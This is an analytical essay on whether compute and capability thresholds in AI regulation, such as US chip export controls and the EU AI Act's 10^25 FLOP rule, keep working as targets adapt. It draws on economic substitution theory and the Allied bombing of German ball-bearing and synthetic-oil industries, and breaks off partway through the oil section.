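# Whether compute and capability thresholds in AI controls keep working as their targets adapt

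## What AI thresholds are and what they assume

An AI threshold is a value on a measured scale above which a licence requirement, a legal duty or a ban applies. Governments set thresholds for the speed of computer chips and the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Governments and AI companies also set them for what a finished model can do in tests. Thresholds are practical because a chip's speed is on its data sheet and a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before starting it, whereas nobody has a direct measure of how dangerous an AI system is. But the companies and states that a threshold restrains can change what they buy, rent or build, and the measured value may then stop tracking the danger.

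In November 2026 the US extended its controls on AI chips to cover remote use, after the companies they targeted had adapted. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies turned to renting the computing power of chips in other companies' data centres, often in Malaysia. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had itself advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. By autumn 2026 renting supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress, reported in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The new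 rule, in force since 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for chips bound for any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries.

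### Chip speed, training compute and tested ability

US chip controls rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words; written out, it is

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation.

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre chip so common that analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents". It peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832 TPP. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 does roughly half as many 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about the same at either length. For a group of chips, BIS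 adds up the individual figures, and its November 2026 threshold of 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" corresponds to about 758 H100s.

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defines training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which Heim warns against confusing with FLOP/s, a measure of speed. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also uses 10^26. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a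 rough estimate by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $7–10 million and one of 10^26 ten times that. The estimate is now old, and hardware has become cheaper since.

A company can stay below the threshold on computing speed and still pass the threshold on training compute by training for longer. A cluster exactly at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold can perform 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. Running continuously at its peak, it would reach 10^25 operations in 77 days and 10^26 in a little over two years. No real training run sustains the peak. At 40% of it, the cluster would take about six months to reach 10^25 operations and just over five years to reach 10^26.

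The European and Californian thresholds are not meant to count inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it answers or acts. A developer who gets better results by letting a finished model work longer on each question does not add to that model's training total. A limit on chips restricts both training and inference, because both use the same chips.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do rather than on the inputs used to train it. It might depend, for example, on whether the model gives real help towards building a biological weapon or can break into a defended network. Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act leaves room for such thresholds by also allowing classification based on "indicators and benchmarks". But most capability thresholds in use are ones that AI companies have written into their own safety policies. The UK also relies on tests, but it has no statutory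 threshold, and its AI Security Institute examines models before release by agreement with the developers.

The main legal thresholds in force at the end of November 2026 are these:

| Rule | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, as revised in October 2023 | 4,800 TPP per chip, or a lower TPP combined with high performance for the chip's size | Licence needed for China, normally refused |
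| US licensing policy of January 2026 | Below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Case-by-case review for China, if the applicant meets set conditions |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP available to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | Licence needed to supply the data centre |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reporting |
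| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations of training compute | Safety disclosures and incident reporting |

### Denial and scrutiny

The American thresholds in the table can deny a company something, while the European and Californian ones let a developer train a model of any size but impose duties if it crosses the threshold. Heim defends training-compute thresholds in this lighter role, as a trigger for evaluating a model more closely. A crude threshold does less harm in this role because the evaluation can clear a harmless model, but a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't trigger the evaluation.

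BIS once tried to use a training-compute threshold to block exports. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required an export licence for the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and BIS would by default refuse licences for destinations outside a list of US partners, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, so there is no record of how such a threshold would have performed.

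Licensing is less strict than a ban but stricter than a reporting requirement. In January 2026, BIS moved licence applications for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). The November rule combines licensing with reporting. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports (National Law Review, 2026).

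A company that gets round a denial gains the chips, while one that gets round a reporting duty avoids some paperwork and scrutiny, and will probably end up with a weaker model if it does so by training with less computation. We should therefore expect companies to put far more effort into getting round the chip controls than into getting round Article 51.

### Four premises

Behind almost every control of this kind, whether or not its drafters spell it out, is an argument with four premises:

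1. Necessity: the harmful use needs the input.
2. Control: authorities can measure the input and keep it from particular users.
3. No timely replacement: the target cannot reach the same end by other means soon enough to matter.
4. Redrawing: the controller can move the line faster than the target adapts.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ties advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance, and adds that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design of all of these. This supports the claim that the chips help these activities, which is weaker than the claim that the activities need them. A weapons programme may well benefit from an H100 and still manage with an older chip. Scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute perform better, give firmer support to training-compute thresholds.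 Heim infers that a developer cannot simply avoid the threshold by using less compute, because that would also reduce capability and therefore risk. But he limits this inference to a given architecture and algorithm, and as methods improve, developers can reach the same performance with less compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes the clearest case for controlling computing power. Computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of electricity; excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers; and quantifiable. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or measure. But Ansari also finds that existing rules rely on many assumptions that nobody can yet check. Regulators in the EU and the US have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent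 technical means of verifying them. Chip controls assume that someone can tell where a chip goes after it is sold, and that restricted companies cannot get equivalent power through the cloud or by combining slower chips. Ansari listed the cloud problem in April 2026, seven months before BIS acted on it.

Most of the dispute is about replacement. Harned describes several techniques that could weaken a training-compute threshold, including distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company could keep a model above 10^25 FLOP out of the European market and sell only a smaller model distilled from it there, though Harned adds that regulators could still classify the smaller model by its benchmark results. Harned also cites an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models, each below 10^26, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated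 benchmark. The experiment shows that "the training compute of a model" is hard to apply to a product that consists of several models. It does not show that small models can match one above 10^26, because GPT-4o may itself have been below that threshold. In April 2024, a month before GPT-4o came out, Heim knew of no public model above it.

BIS has argued openly that speed matters when it redraws controls. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the October 2022 controls, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. Its own revisions have taken longer than that. In October 2023 it dropped a test based on how fast chips exchange data and added one for "performance density", so that buyers could not assemble many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced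 Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. That change took effect thirteen months after the original rule. The remote-access rule came eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of it, since a bill to grant such authority has not become law.

In the EU, Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 figure, but Ansari notes that it contains no formula for doing so, while the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about twenty months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while better methods allow capable models to fall below it.

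These premises are not independent. A controller that can redraw a threshold quickly can tolerate a target that quickly finds substitutes. A reporting threshold can work even if training compute is not strictly necessary for dangerous ability, as long as the two usually go together.

### What counts as working

People who disagree about whether a control is effective often have different outcomes in mind. A control may permanently deny the target a capability, delay when the target gets it, raise its cost so that the target gets less for the same money, or alert a government to an activity while it can still respond. Denial requires all four premises to hold for as long as the danger lasts. Delay is possible even if the third premise eventually fails. Notice depends mostly on measurement and honest reports.

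Researchers in the US and China estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months, according to Mint. Controls that leave a rival six months behind have failed if their aim was denial. They may have succeeded in delaying China, but only if they caused the gap, which the estimate alone cannot establish, and if six months is long enough to be useful. Renting is a similar case, because it gave Chinese customers restricted computing power for years but kept the chips in buildings whose owners the US can pressure. Those owners now have 90 days to obtain a licence or drop the customers, whereas the US has no such leverage over smuggled chips in China.

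### Substitution, evasion and lawful avoidance

Targets can adapt through substitution, evasion or lawful avoidance, which call for different remedies. Substitution means reaching the same end with other inputs, suppliers, designs or methods, as when a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips designs its own and has a foreign factory make them. Evasion means breaking the rule to obtain the restricted input. In one pending US case, prosecutors allege that a company bought at least $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers and sent them to China, and that a visiting export-control officer saw dummy servers bearing stickers from the real ones. Lawful avoidance means changing a product or an arrangement so that it falls outside the rule's wording, as renting did according to BIS's earlier advice.

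That last boundary is contested. BIS now maintains that a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already applied where such a company was the main remote user of a data centre. National Law Review treats the claim with open amusement, but if BIS is right, some of what was regarded as avoidance was actually evasion.

More inspectors help against evasion but not avoidance, which requires the controller to rewrite the rule. Neither remedy works against a substitute that the target can make entirely by itself. Restricting one route can also push targets to another. According to Mint, people in the industry expect some small operators with only Chinese customers to turn to smuggling now that renting needs a licence.

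No single body of evidence tests all four premises. Economic theory and the records of the Allied bombing of German industry bear on replacement, though the bombing put far more pressure on industry than any export rule does. Histories of trade sanctions indicate how often restrictions achieve their aims, though those aims vary widely. American limits on computer exports before the AI era test redrawing, because officials had to keep revising them as ordinary machines became faster. Measurements of how performance changes with training compute test necessity, and also how quickly better methods can substitute for hardware. The chip rules since 2022 and estimates of what reaches China test control. The quality of Chinese models reflects all four premises at once, so it is the most relevant evidence but also the hardest to attribute to any one cause. Tests of dangerous abilities bear on whether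 a capability threshold could be used where a threshold on chips or training compute no longer works.

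## Economic theory: substitution and adaptation to a threshold

Military planners in both world wars assumed that an enemy could not replace a lost input in time, and the results often surprised them. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in a 1962 article on how the Allies chose bombing targets in Germany. He developed the idea in a 1963 book, *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*, about how Britain fed itself through the Napoleonic War and two world wars. Most of his argument about grain and steel also applies to chips.

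### Necessary uses

Olson disagreed with planners who looked for goods that the enemy could not do without. He wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury" (quoted in a VoxEU column on the economics of the Second World War). A rich country, for example, uses grain both for bread, which keeps people alive, and to feed animals for meat. When it loses part of its grain, it gives up some of the meat and keeps the bread. The damage is therefore the value of the uses it gives up, which are the ones it valued least.

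Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months, and higher home production made up only part of the difference. Yet calories per person stayed roughly constant, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes. Some countries that had been close to self-sufficient in food fared worse. According to VoxEU, they were poorer, and so had fewer inessential uses to cut, or their economies were too fragmented to move food where it was needed.

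Olson even denied that food was more essential than other goods at the margin. In a well-connected market economy, people adjust their spending until the last pound spent on food is worth about as much to them as the last pound spent on anything else. Losing a little food then does no more harm than losing shoes of the same value. This holds only for the last few units, because each further cut falls on a use that people value more.

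The effect of a supply limit therefore depends heavily on how much of the supply the feared use takes. If the target's government can send the input wherever it likes, a use that takes 10% of the original supply continues undisturbed until the country has lost more than 90%. A use that takes 60% runs short once losses pass 40%. A weapons-design project that needs a very small share of a country's AI chips is like the first case, and a national effort to train the largest models may be closer to the second. The same limit could badly slow training of the largest models without affecting the weapons project.

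Licences for approved uses have a related problem, which VoxEU illustrates with American wartime aid to the Soviet Union. The US gave the aid strictly to support Soviet fighting power, but it partly replaced Soviet resources, so the Soviet authorities could move some of their own into consumption and investment. By the same logic, a chip licensed for a civilian purpose can free another for military use, even if the buyer complies fully with the licence.

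A small industry is easy to rebuild because the workers and capital it needs are a minor part of what the whole economy can divert. Germany rebuilt its ball bearing industry this way. This offsets the advantage of choosing a small industry as a target, which is that a few raids, or a short list of controlled items, will cover it. The reasoning is weaker when the obstacle is know-how. The industry that makes chipmaking machines is small compared with the Chinese economy, but money alone has never been enough to enter it.

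Olson thought attacks on supply failed mainly against rich economies and when the interruption was partial, and he gave German synthetic oil as a case where the target ran out of substitutes. Harrison (2022), in *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson*, makes the general point that adapting costs the target something, though usually less than stopping everything that depended on the lost input.

### Five margins of adjustment

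Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, draw on case studies spanning three centuries. Attackers often expected the target either to give in or to put up with the damage, but targets rarely did either. Some responded militarily. Their economic responses, ordered roughly from the soonest to help to the latest, were using slack, reallocation, redesign, finding new suppliers and building new capacity.

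Slack means stocks, idle capacity and uses that hardly anyone will miss. A buyer who has stored six months' normal consumption and loses half of the incoming supply can carry on unchanged for a year. In this respect, a loss of supply is easier to withstand for chips than for food or fuel, because using a chip does not consume it. A company that can buy no more chips keeps its existing computing power for as long as the hardware lasts. Its computing power stops growing, which hurts the company if its rivals are growing quickly but hardly matters if it already has enough for what it wants to do.

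Reallocation takes the input away from other users who need it, so much depends on whether the target's government can impose that loss. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, finds that the Nazi dictatorship pushed most of the burden of bombing onto civilians. A state that can order cloud companies to hand over capacity can reallocate more easily than one that must outbid them for it.

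Redesign changes the product so that it needs less of the input, or none. After the raids on Germany's bearing factories, manufacturers found that simple bearings would do in many places where they had insisted on ball bearings, according to an account in The Economist quoted by Econlib. In AI, redesign can mean writing software that gets more out of slower chips, or choosing a smaller model. Dallas adds in *Rethinking Export Controls*, a paper on American controls and China, that a target may reach the same strategic goal by a different technical route, so that the controlled product no longer matters.

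New suppliers can be allies, neutral traders or smugglers. American officials have long tried to anticipate them by asking whether a technology is available outside the US, and analysts often measure the strength of a chokepoint by the American share of the world market. Dallas thinks this breeds overconfidence, and warns of "mirage" chokepoints. A high market share gives leverage only if the controlled item is part of a linear supply chain and the final product is necessary for what China is trying to do. Market share also shows only who sells today, not how long a competitor would need to start selling. A supplier may have 90% of a market merely because nobody has had a reason to challenge it.

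Building new capacity is usually the slowest way to adapt, and the quicker ways matter partly because they give the target time to build. Germany, for example, used stocks to cover the gap while it built replacement plants. A target that expects a restriction can also start early, as the Axis powers did in the 1930s when they tried to become self-sufficient before going to war.

Broadberry and Harrison point out that, through that preparation, the Axis countries had already replaced the imports that were easy to replace, so they increasingly bought abroad only what they could not make at any price. As their trade shrank, each remaining unit became more valuable. Broadberry and Harrison generalise this into a model with several periods. In the first, the target absorbs the loss by drawing on its reserves and cutting its least important uses, so the loss has no apparent effect. In the next,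 it has fewer reserves and everything costs more to produce, so another loss of the same size does more harm. This can continue only as long as the population will tolerate it.

If this model applied fully to chips, the later rounds of a control would hurt the target more than the early ones, and a controller who saw no effect at first should keep going. The model probably applies to stocks and easy redesigns, which a target can use up. But new capacity can improve over time. A factory that makes poor chips at great cost in its first year may make better ones in its fifth, and engineers who have learned how to build something keep that knowledge when the rules tighten. So a control may become more effective as stocks and easy redesigns run out, but less effective as new capacity improves, and the theory does not establish which effect is larger.

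### What elasticity does and does not buy

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when one becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Olson criticised planning models of his day for assuming zero elasticity, because under that assumption the loss of a single input is always crippling.

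A standard formula shows what follows from other values. Let R be the restricted input and S the other one, both equal to 1 before the restriction, with equal weight in production. Then

output = (½R^ρ + ½S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity.

The formula raises each input to a power that depends on the elasticity, takes the average, and then undoes the power. At an elasticity of 0.5 the power is −1, so the formula averages reciprocals. If R falls to one half, its reciprocal is 2, the average of 2 and 1 is 1.5, and output is 1/1.5, or 67% of what it was. At an elasticity of 2 the power is ½, so the formula averages square roots. The square root of one half is 0.71, its average with 1 is 0.85, and output is the square of that, or 73% of what it was.

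The table gives the loss of output for four elasticities. The formula reduces to the smaller of the two inputs when the elasticity is zero, and to their geometric mean when it is one.

| Elasticity | R halved, S fixed | R halved, S grows by half | R cut by 90%, S fixed | R cut by 90%, S grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% | 68% | 61% |
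| 2 | 27% | 7% | 57% | 41% |

If the other input is fixed, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2 reduces the loss from a halved supply by only six percentage points, because there is nothing extra to substitute with. If the other input can grow by half, the same change in elasticity reduces the loss from 25% to 7%. The effect of restricting chips therefore depends both on how easily older chips can replace the restricted ones and on how many older chips, and how much extra electricity and engineering time to make them useful, the target can get.

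Substitution does much less to offset deep cuts. If the target loses 90% of the restricted input and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, using 50% more of the other input barely helps. This fits Olson's view that partial interruptions are the ones economies absorb easily. Leaks also matter more after a deep cut, because smuggling or renting that raises supply from 10% to 50% of its former level helps the target much more than the same quantity would if supply were already ample.

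Expanding the other input also takes time. Suppose a project would normally take twelve months, the restricted input is halved, and the elasticity of substitution is 2. If the other input never grows, the project takes about sixteen and a half months. If it grows by half immediately, the project takes just under thirteen months. If that growth arrives after six months, the project takes a little over fourteen, and if it arrives after two years, the project has already finished. A substitute that works very well in the long run may therefore be no help to someone who needs the result this year. The controller, however, may gain nothing from a delay of only four months.

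The formula counts lost output but not what the target spends on expanding the other input, so the 7% figure understates the target's total loss. It also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across uses, which was Olson's main concern. Finally, it assumes that methods stay the same. If better methods raised output from any given set of inputs by 37%, they would offset the entire 27% loss, though rivals who adopted the same methods would advance too.

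### Why companies gather below a threshold

So far we have treated the restriction only as a loss of supply. A threshold also gives companies a reason to change what they make, because a product slightly above the threshold leaves them much worse off than one slightly below it.

Tax economists call such a jump a notch. Under an ordinary graduated income tax, crossing a threshold raises the tax rate only on income above it. At a notch, crossing the threshold raises the tax on all income, so a person just over the line can take home less than someone just under it. Taxpayers should therefore cluster below the line and leave a gap above it. In a 2013 study of Pakistani income-tax records, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found both. They also found that most taxpayers who would have been better off earning less had stayed above the line, and attributed this to obstacles such as inattention and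 the difficulty of adjusting income.

Companies that design products have fewer such obstacles. *Car Notches* (2012), by James Sallee and Joel Slemrod, showed that when fuel-economy rules had cut-offs, carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to land just on the favourable side. Chip designers work with similar precision, and Nvidia has designed chips to fit the US rules.

The heavier the burden of being above a compute threshold, the larger the planned training runs that developers will cut back to stay under it. A developer loses more by cutting back the further its ideal amount of compute is above the threshold. In the simplest version of the economic model, this loss grows with the square of the distance. Developers then cut back if their ideal is within a distance of the threshold proportional to the square root of the burden, so a burden four times as heavy doubles that distance.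 A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might well trim it to stay under the EU threshold, but one planning ten times that amount would lose far too much for avoiding some reports to be worthwhile.

Clustering does not by itself mean that a rule has failed. If the controller is worried about speed, and a designer slows a chip down to qualify for export, the rule has achieved something. A problem arises when designers can hold down the measured quantity while improving the product for the feared use in unmeasured ways. BIS added performance density in 2023 to try to close one such route. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that this revision covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. They may be right about chip design, but renting the same chips remained legal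 for another three years.

### Proxies under pressure

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed more generally that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. People usually quote a later, blunter version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

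The known relationship between a model's training compute and its abilities comes from models whose developers had no reason to limit compute. They used as much as they could afford, and abilities rose with it. If a rule burdens models above a compute threshold, some developers will stay below it and improve abilities in other ways, by letting the model work longer on each question or by distilling a stronger model. Models below the threshold will then be more capable than the earlier relationship implied.

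How much this damages a proxy depends on why the proxy tracked the danger. If a school's library predicts good exam results only because rich families choose schools with libraries, buying books to meet a target will not improve the results. Training compute is a better proxy because, as Heim argued, a developer that cuts it also gets a less capable model, unless it finds and pays for a replacement. The link between compute and danger should therefore weaken without disappearing, and it should weaken most where the penalty for exceeding the threshold is heaviest. This means compute should remain a more reliable proxy when crossing the threshold triggers a reporting duty than when it triggers outright denial.

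A proxy can also become outdated without anyone trying to avoid it, as when developers adopt a better training method to save money and capable models fall below a fixed threshold. This looks the same as avoidance in the data, but the remedy is different. Regulators can handle this drift by updating the threshold on a schedule. Developers who are deliberately avoiding the threshold will cluster below the new one too, so regulators have to measure something closer to the harm, or measure several things at once. Each additional measure makes the rule harder to satisfy only on paper, but also gives lawyers and engineers another definition to try to exploit.

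### Access and performance

Better methods help everyone who can use them, including the leaders, so some researchers conclude that falling compute requirements are less of a problem for controls than they seem. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the underlying model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Compute efficiency is the performance a developer gets for a given spending on training, and it rises when hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve. When it rises, more developers can afford to reach any given level of ability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect).

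Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and a leader can use 10^27 FLOP while a follower can use 10^25. Only the leader has the capability. If algorithms then become ten times as efficient, the capability takes only 10^25 FLOP, so the follower has it too. The leader can now do what would previously have taken 10^28 FLOP, and still has a hundred times the follower's effective compute.

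Aarne and Petrie use this reasoning to answer critics of compute thresholds. They argue that those with the most compute will very likely stay ahead and can use their better models to develop countermeasures. They conclude that an international scheme need only govern the frontier as it moves, rather than maintain a fixed limit on ability forever.

This is a good answer when the harm depends on relative capability. If a government fears that a rival's AI will outperform its own in planning a campaign or developing weapons, the threat depends on the gap between the two, which the performance effect preserves. A control that limits the rival to a hundredth of the government's compute keeps working however efficient algorithms become, at least until more compute stops bringing useful gains.

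But suppose the feared harm comes from a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Such a model is just as dangerous when somebody else has a better one. The follower in the example has crossed the threshold, and the leader's extra ability helps only if it produced a defence while the leader alone had the dangerous ability. With the quantities of hardware fixed, the leader's time alone with that ability is the doubling time of efficiency multiplied by the number of doublings needed to close the gap. A hundredfold gap takes about 6.6 doublings to close, so if efficiency doubled every year, the leader would have between six and seven years.

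By the same arithmetic, halving the follower's hardware adds exactly one doubling. On these assumptions, chip controls that deny a rival half of its chips would keep it from a fixed dangerous capability for one more year, and controls that deny it 90% would do so for about three years and four months. This calculation assumes that methods spread to everyone at once. Secret methods would lengthen the delay, while the release of a capable open-weight model could end it immediately, because a follower could then run that model without training its own.

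Whether the time is enough depends on the defence. A leader that finds flaws in widely used software can report them, and the makers can issue corrections within weeks, though many users will be slow to install them. A defence against a new pathogen may need vaccines, factories and trials, and better models speed up only some of that work. An attacker also needs only one unprotected victim. Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of uncontrolled computing power might pose a significant threat. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover new abilities first, but they also urge governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities are widely available. So the performance effect makes up for the access effect where rank matters, but against a fixed level of harm it only gives time to prepare.

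The two kinds of harm also call for opposite changes to a training-compute threshold, so no single figure, whether 10^25 or 10^26, can address both for long. Regulators have to raise the threshold as the leading models grow to keep covering the most advanced models without burdening ordinary ones, but they have to lower it as methods improve to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability.

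### The missing numbers

The theory identifies which elasticities and delays matter, but their sizes have to come from evidence, and they are hard to measure even for familiar goods. In March 2022 Harrison cited an early estimate that a sudden stop of Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of its national income. The top of that range is six times the bottom, even though Germany has excellent statistics and engineers have understood energy for a century. In his 2020 paper he noted that calculating what any one bombing raid cost the German war economy would require a model of that whole economy, which nobody had built.

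Substitution is even harder to predict for chips. An elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes is a poor guide to what happens when a buyer loses nearly all of its supply, and the elasticity rises as engineers learn to work with substitutes. No one can derive from theory how many months a Chinese company needs to make a model train well on domestic chips.

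## Wartime records: the bombing of German industry

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey measured how long German industry took to adapt to Allied bombing and how much adaptation saved. The US Secretary of War set up the Survey in November 1944, on President Roosevelt's instructions, to find out what the bombing had done to Germany. Its staff of more than a thousand followed the front line into several hundred plants and cities, collected production records and interrogated thousands of Germans. Its *Summary Report* (1945) gives the main findings.

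*The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that the survey's organisers looked for people with no previous connection to air power and recruited many economists and financiers. The investigators could use factory accounts to check two ideas that economists had used to choose targets during the war. An industry's "depth" was how long the enemy would take to run short of finished weapons after losing that industry. Its "cushion" was how much of the industry's output the military could lose without harm.

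Researchers who study export controls rarely see the target's own records. Even complete records of a factory's output after a raid don't show what it would have made without the raid. The investigators relied on comparisons and the opinions of German officials to estimate that, and they had no access to bombing targets in Soviet-held territory.

### Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let parts rotate with little friction. Every German aircraft contained them, as did tanks and trucks. Reichert, in *Schweinfurt*, explains that British target analysts had learned how important bearings were when German bombs hit a British bearing plant and delayed aircraft production. Germany also made about half of its bearings in or near one Bavarian town, Schweinfurt. The planners had therefore found an input that Germany needed and that came from very few places, and the Survey later agreed that German war production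 could not do without it. But they misjudged how much of the supply Germany could spare, and for how long.

On 17 August 1943, 200 American B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 of them did not return. In September the town's plants made 35% of what they had made before the raid. On 14 October the Americans attacked again with 228 bombers. They lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged. Allied fighters did not yet have the range to escort bombers that far into Germany. The Americans stopped making unescorted raids that deep and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

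The fall to 35% applied to about half of the industry, so if plants elsewhere carried on as before, Germany as a whole lost about a third of its bearing production. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a page on a military-history website, contains a translation of signed answers that Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, gave to Allied questions in July 1945. According to Speer, bearings had taken six to eight months to get from the factory to the user before the raids, and officials cut this to two weeks. Designers reduced the use of bearings in various kinds of equipment by 50–60% and put in substitute types. The industry took over machine tools that it had already ordered for new plants, and a special commissioner dispersed and rebuilt production.

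The first of these measures, cutting delivery time from six months to two weeks, probably helped more than it sounds. Bearings that take six months to reach users amount to six months' supply in transit. Shortening the journey therefore released at least five and a half months' worth, enough to cover a shortfall of one third for well over a year if the bearings were of the right types. Germany also drew on ordinary stocks and imported bearings from Sweden. The bombs had also damaged buildings far more than the machines inside them.

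By autumn 1944, production had returned to its pre-raid level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

The raids still harmed German industry. The commissioner had unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials, so other industries went without. Some accounts also describe Germany as closer to running out of bearings than the Survey does. *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter on the American air campaign that defends the choice of target, says that supplies were nearly exhausted just as the plants began to recover, and that factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch cases of bearings. An unnamed German witness, whose answers EUCMH (2022) prints on a companion page, said that the industry never fully regained its original position and that a lack of bearings was one of the things that delayed jet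 aircraft.

### Speer's four months

Speer thought the Allies had picked a good target but failed to keep attacking it. He said the raids had not materially affected essential output, but in the same statement he said a proper campaign would have seriously weakened armaments production for two months and stopped it completely after about four. Defenders of the raids often quote the four months without his conditions. The Allies would have had to attack every bearing plant at once, repeat the attack three or four times two weeks apart, and then hit each attempt at reconstruction with two heavy raids every eight weeks for six months.

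The Allies attacked Schweinfurt twice, 58 days apart, and then left the Germans four months to recover. This was nothing like Speer's programme, but they could hardly have followed it in 1943. They lost 18% of the attacking bombers in the first raid and 27% in the second. Without replacements, four raids at those loss rates would have left between 28% and 45% of the force, and Speer wanted several towns attacked at once. By early 1944 long-range escorts, chiefly the P-51 Mustang, had made deep raids sustainable again, but German industry had had time to disperse.

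There are also reasons to doubt the four-month figure. According to Reichert, Speer warned after the August raid that armament production would suffer within four months if the Americans kept hitting the bearing plants. His 1945 answer may repeat that forecast, which he made before he knew how well the countermeasures would work. Four months is also hard to reconcile with his other figures. If deliveries really took six to eight months, shortening them would have kept users supplied for more than five months even with every plant destroyed, and for longer with more economical designs. But one type of bearing could have run fatally short even if the average supply held up, and the use of motorcycle messengers suggests that some users came close to this.

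The choice of target and the follow-up therefore can't be judged entirely separately. Bearings may have been a good target for an air force that could strike every plant repeatedly, but no air force could do that in 1943. The effectiveness of a trade chokepoint likewise depends on how long the controller can keep up the pressure, and at how many places, as well as how badly the target needs the input.

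### Synthetic oil

From May 1944 the Allies sustained their attacks on one industry, synthetic fuel. Germany had little oil and made most of its liquid fuel from coal, in 13 synthetic plants and three smaller ones that opened that year. These plants were its only source of aviation gasoline. The Survey obtained almost complete production records for the industry, and good ones for the railways, which the Allies attacked heavily from September.

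| Measure | Before the main attacks | During them | Low point recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic oil plants, tons per month | 310,000 | 107,000 (June 1944) | 17,000 (September 1944) |
| Aviation gasoline from those plants, tons per month | 175,000 (April 1944) | 30,000 (July 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) |
| Railway cars loaded per week | 900,000 (mid-August 1944) | 550,000 (late December 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) |

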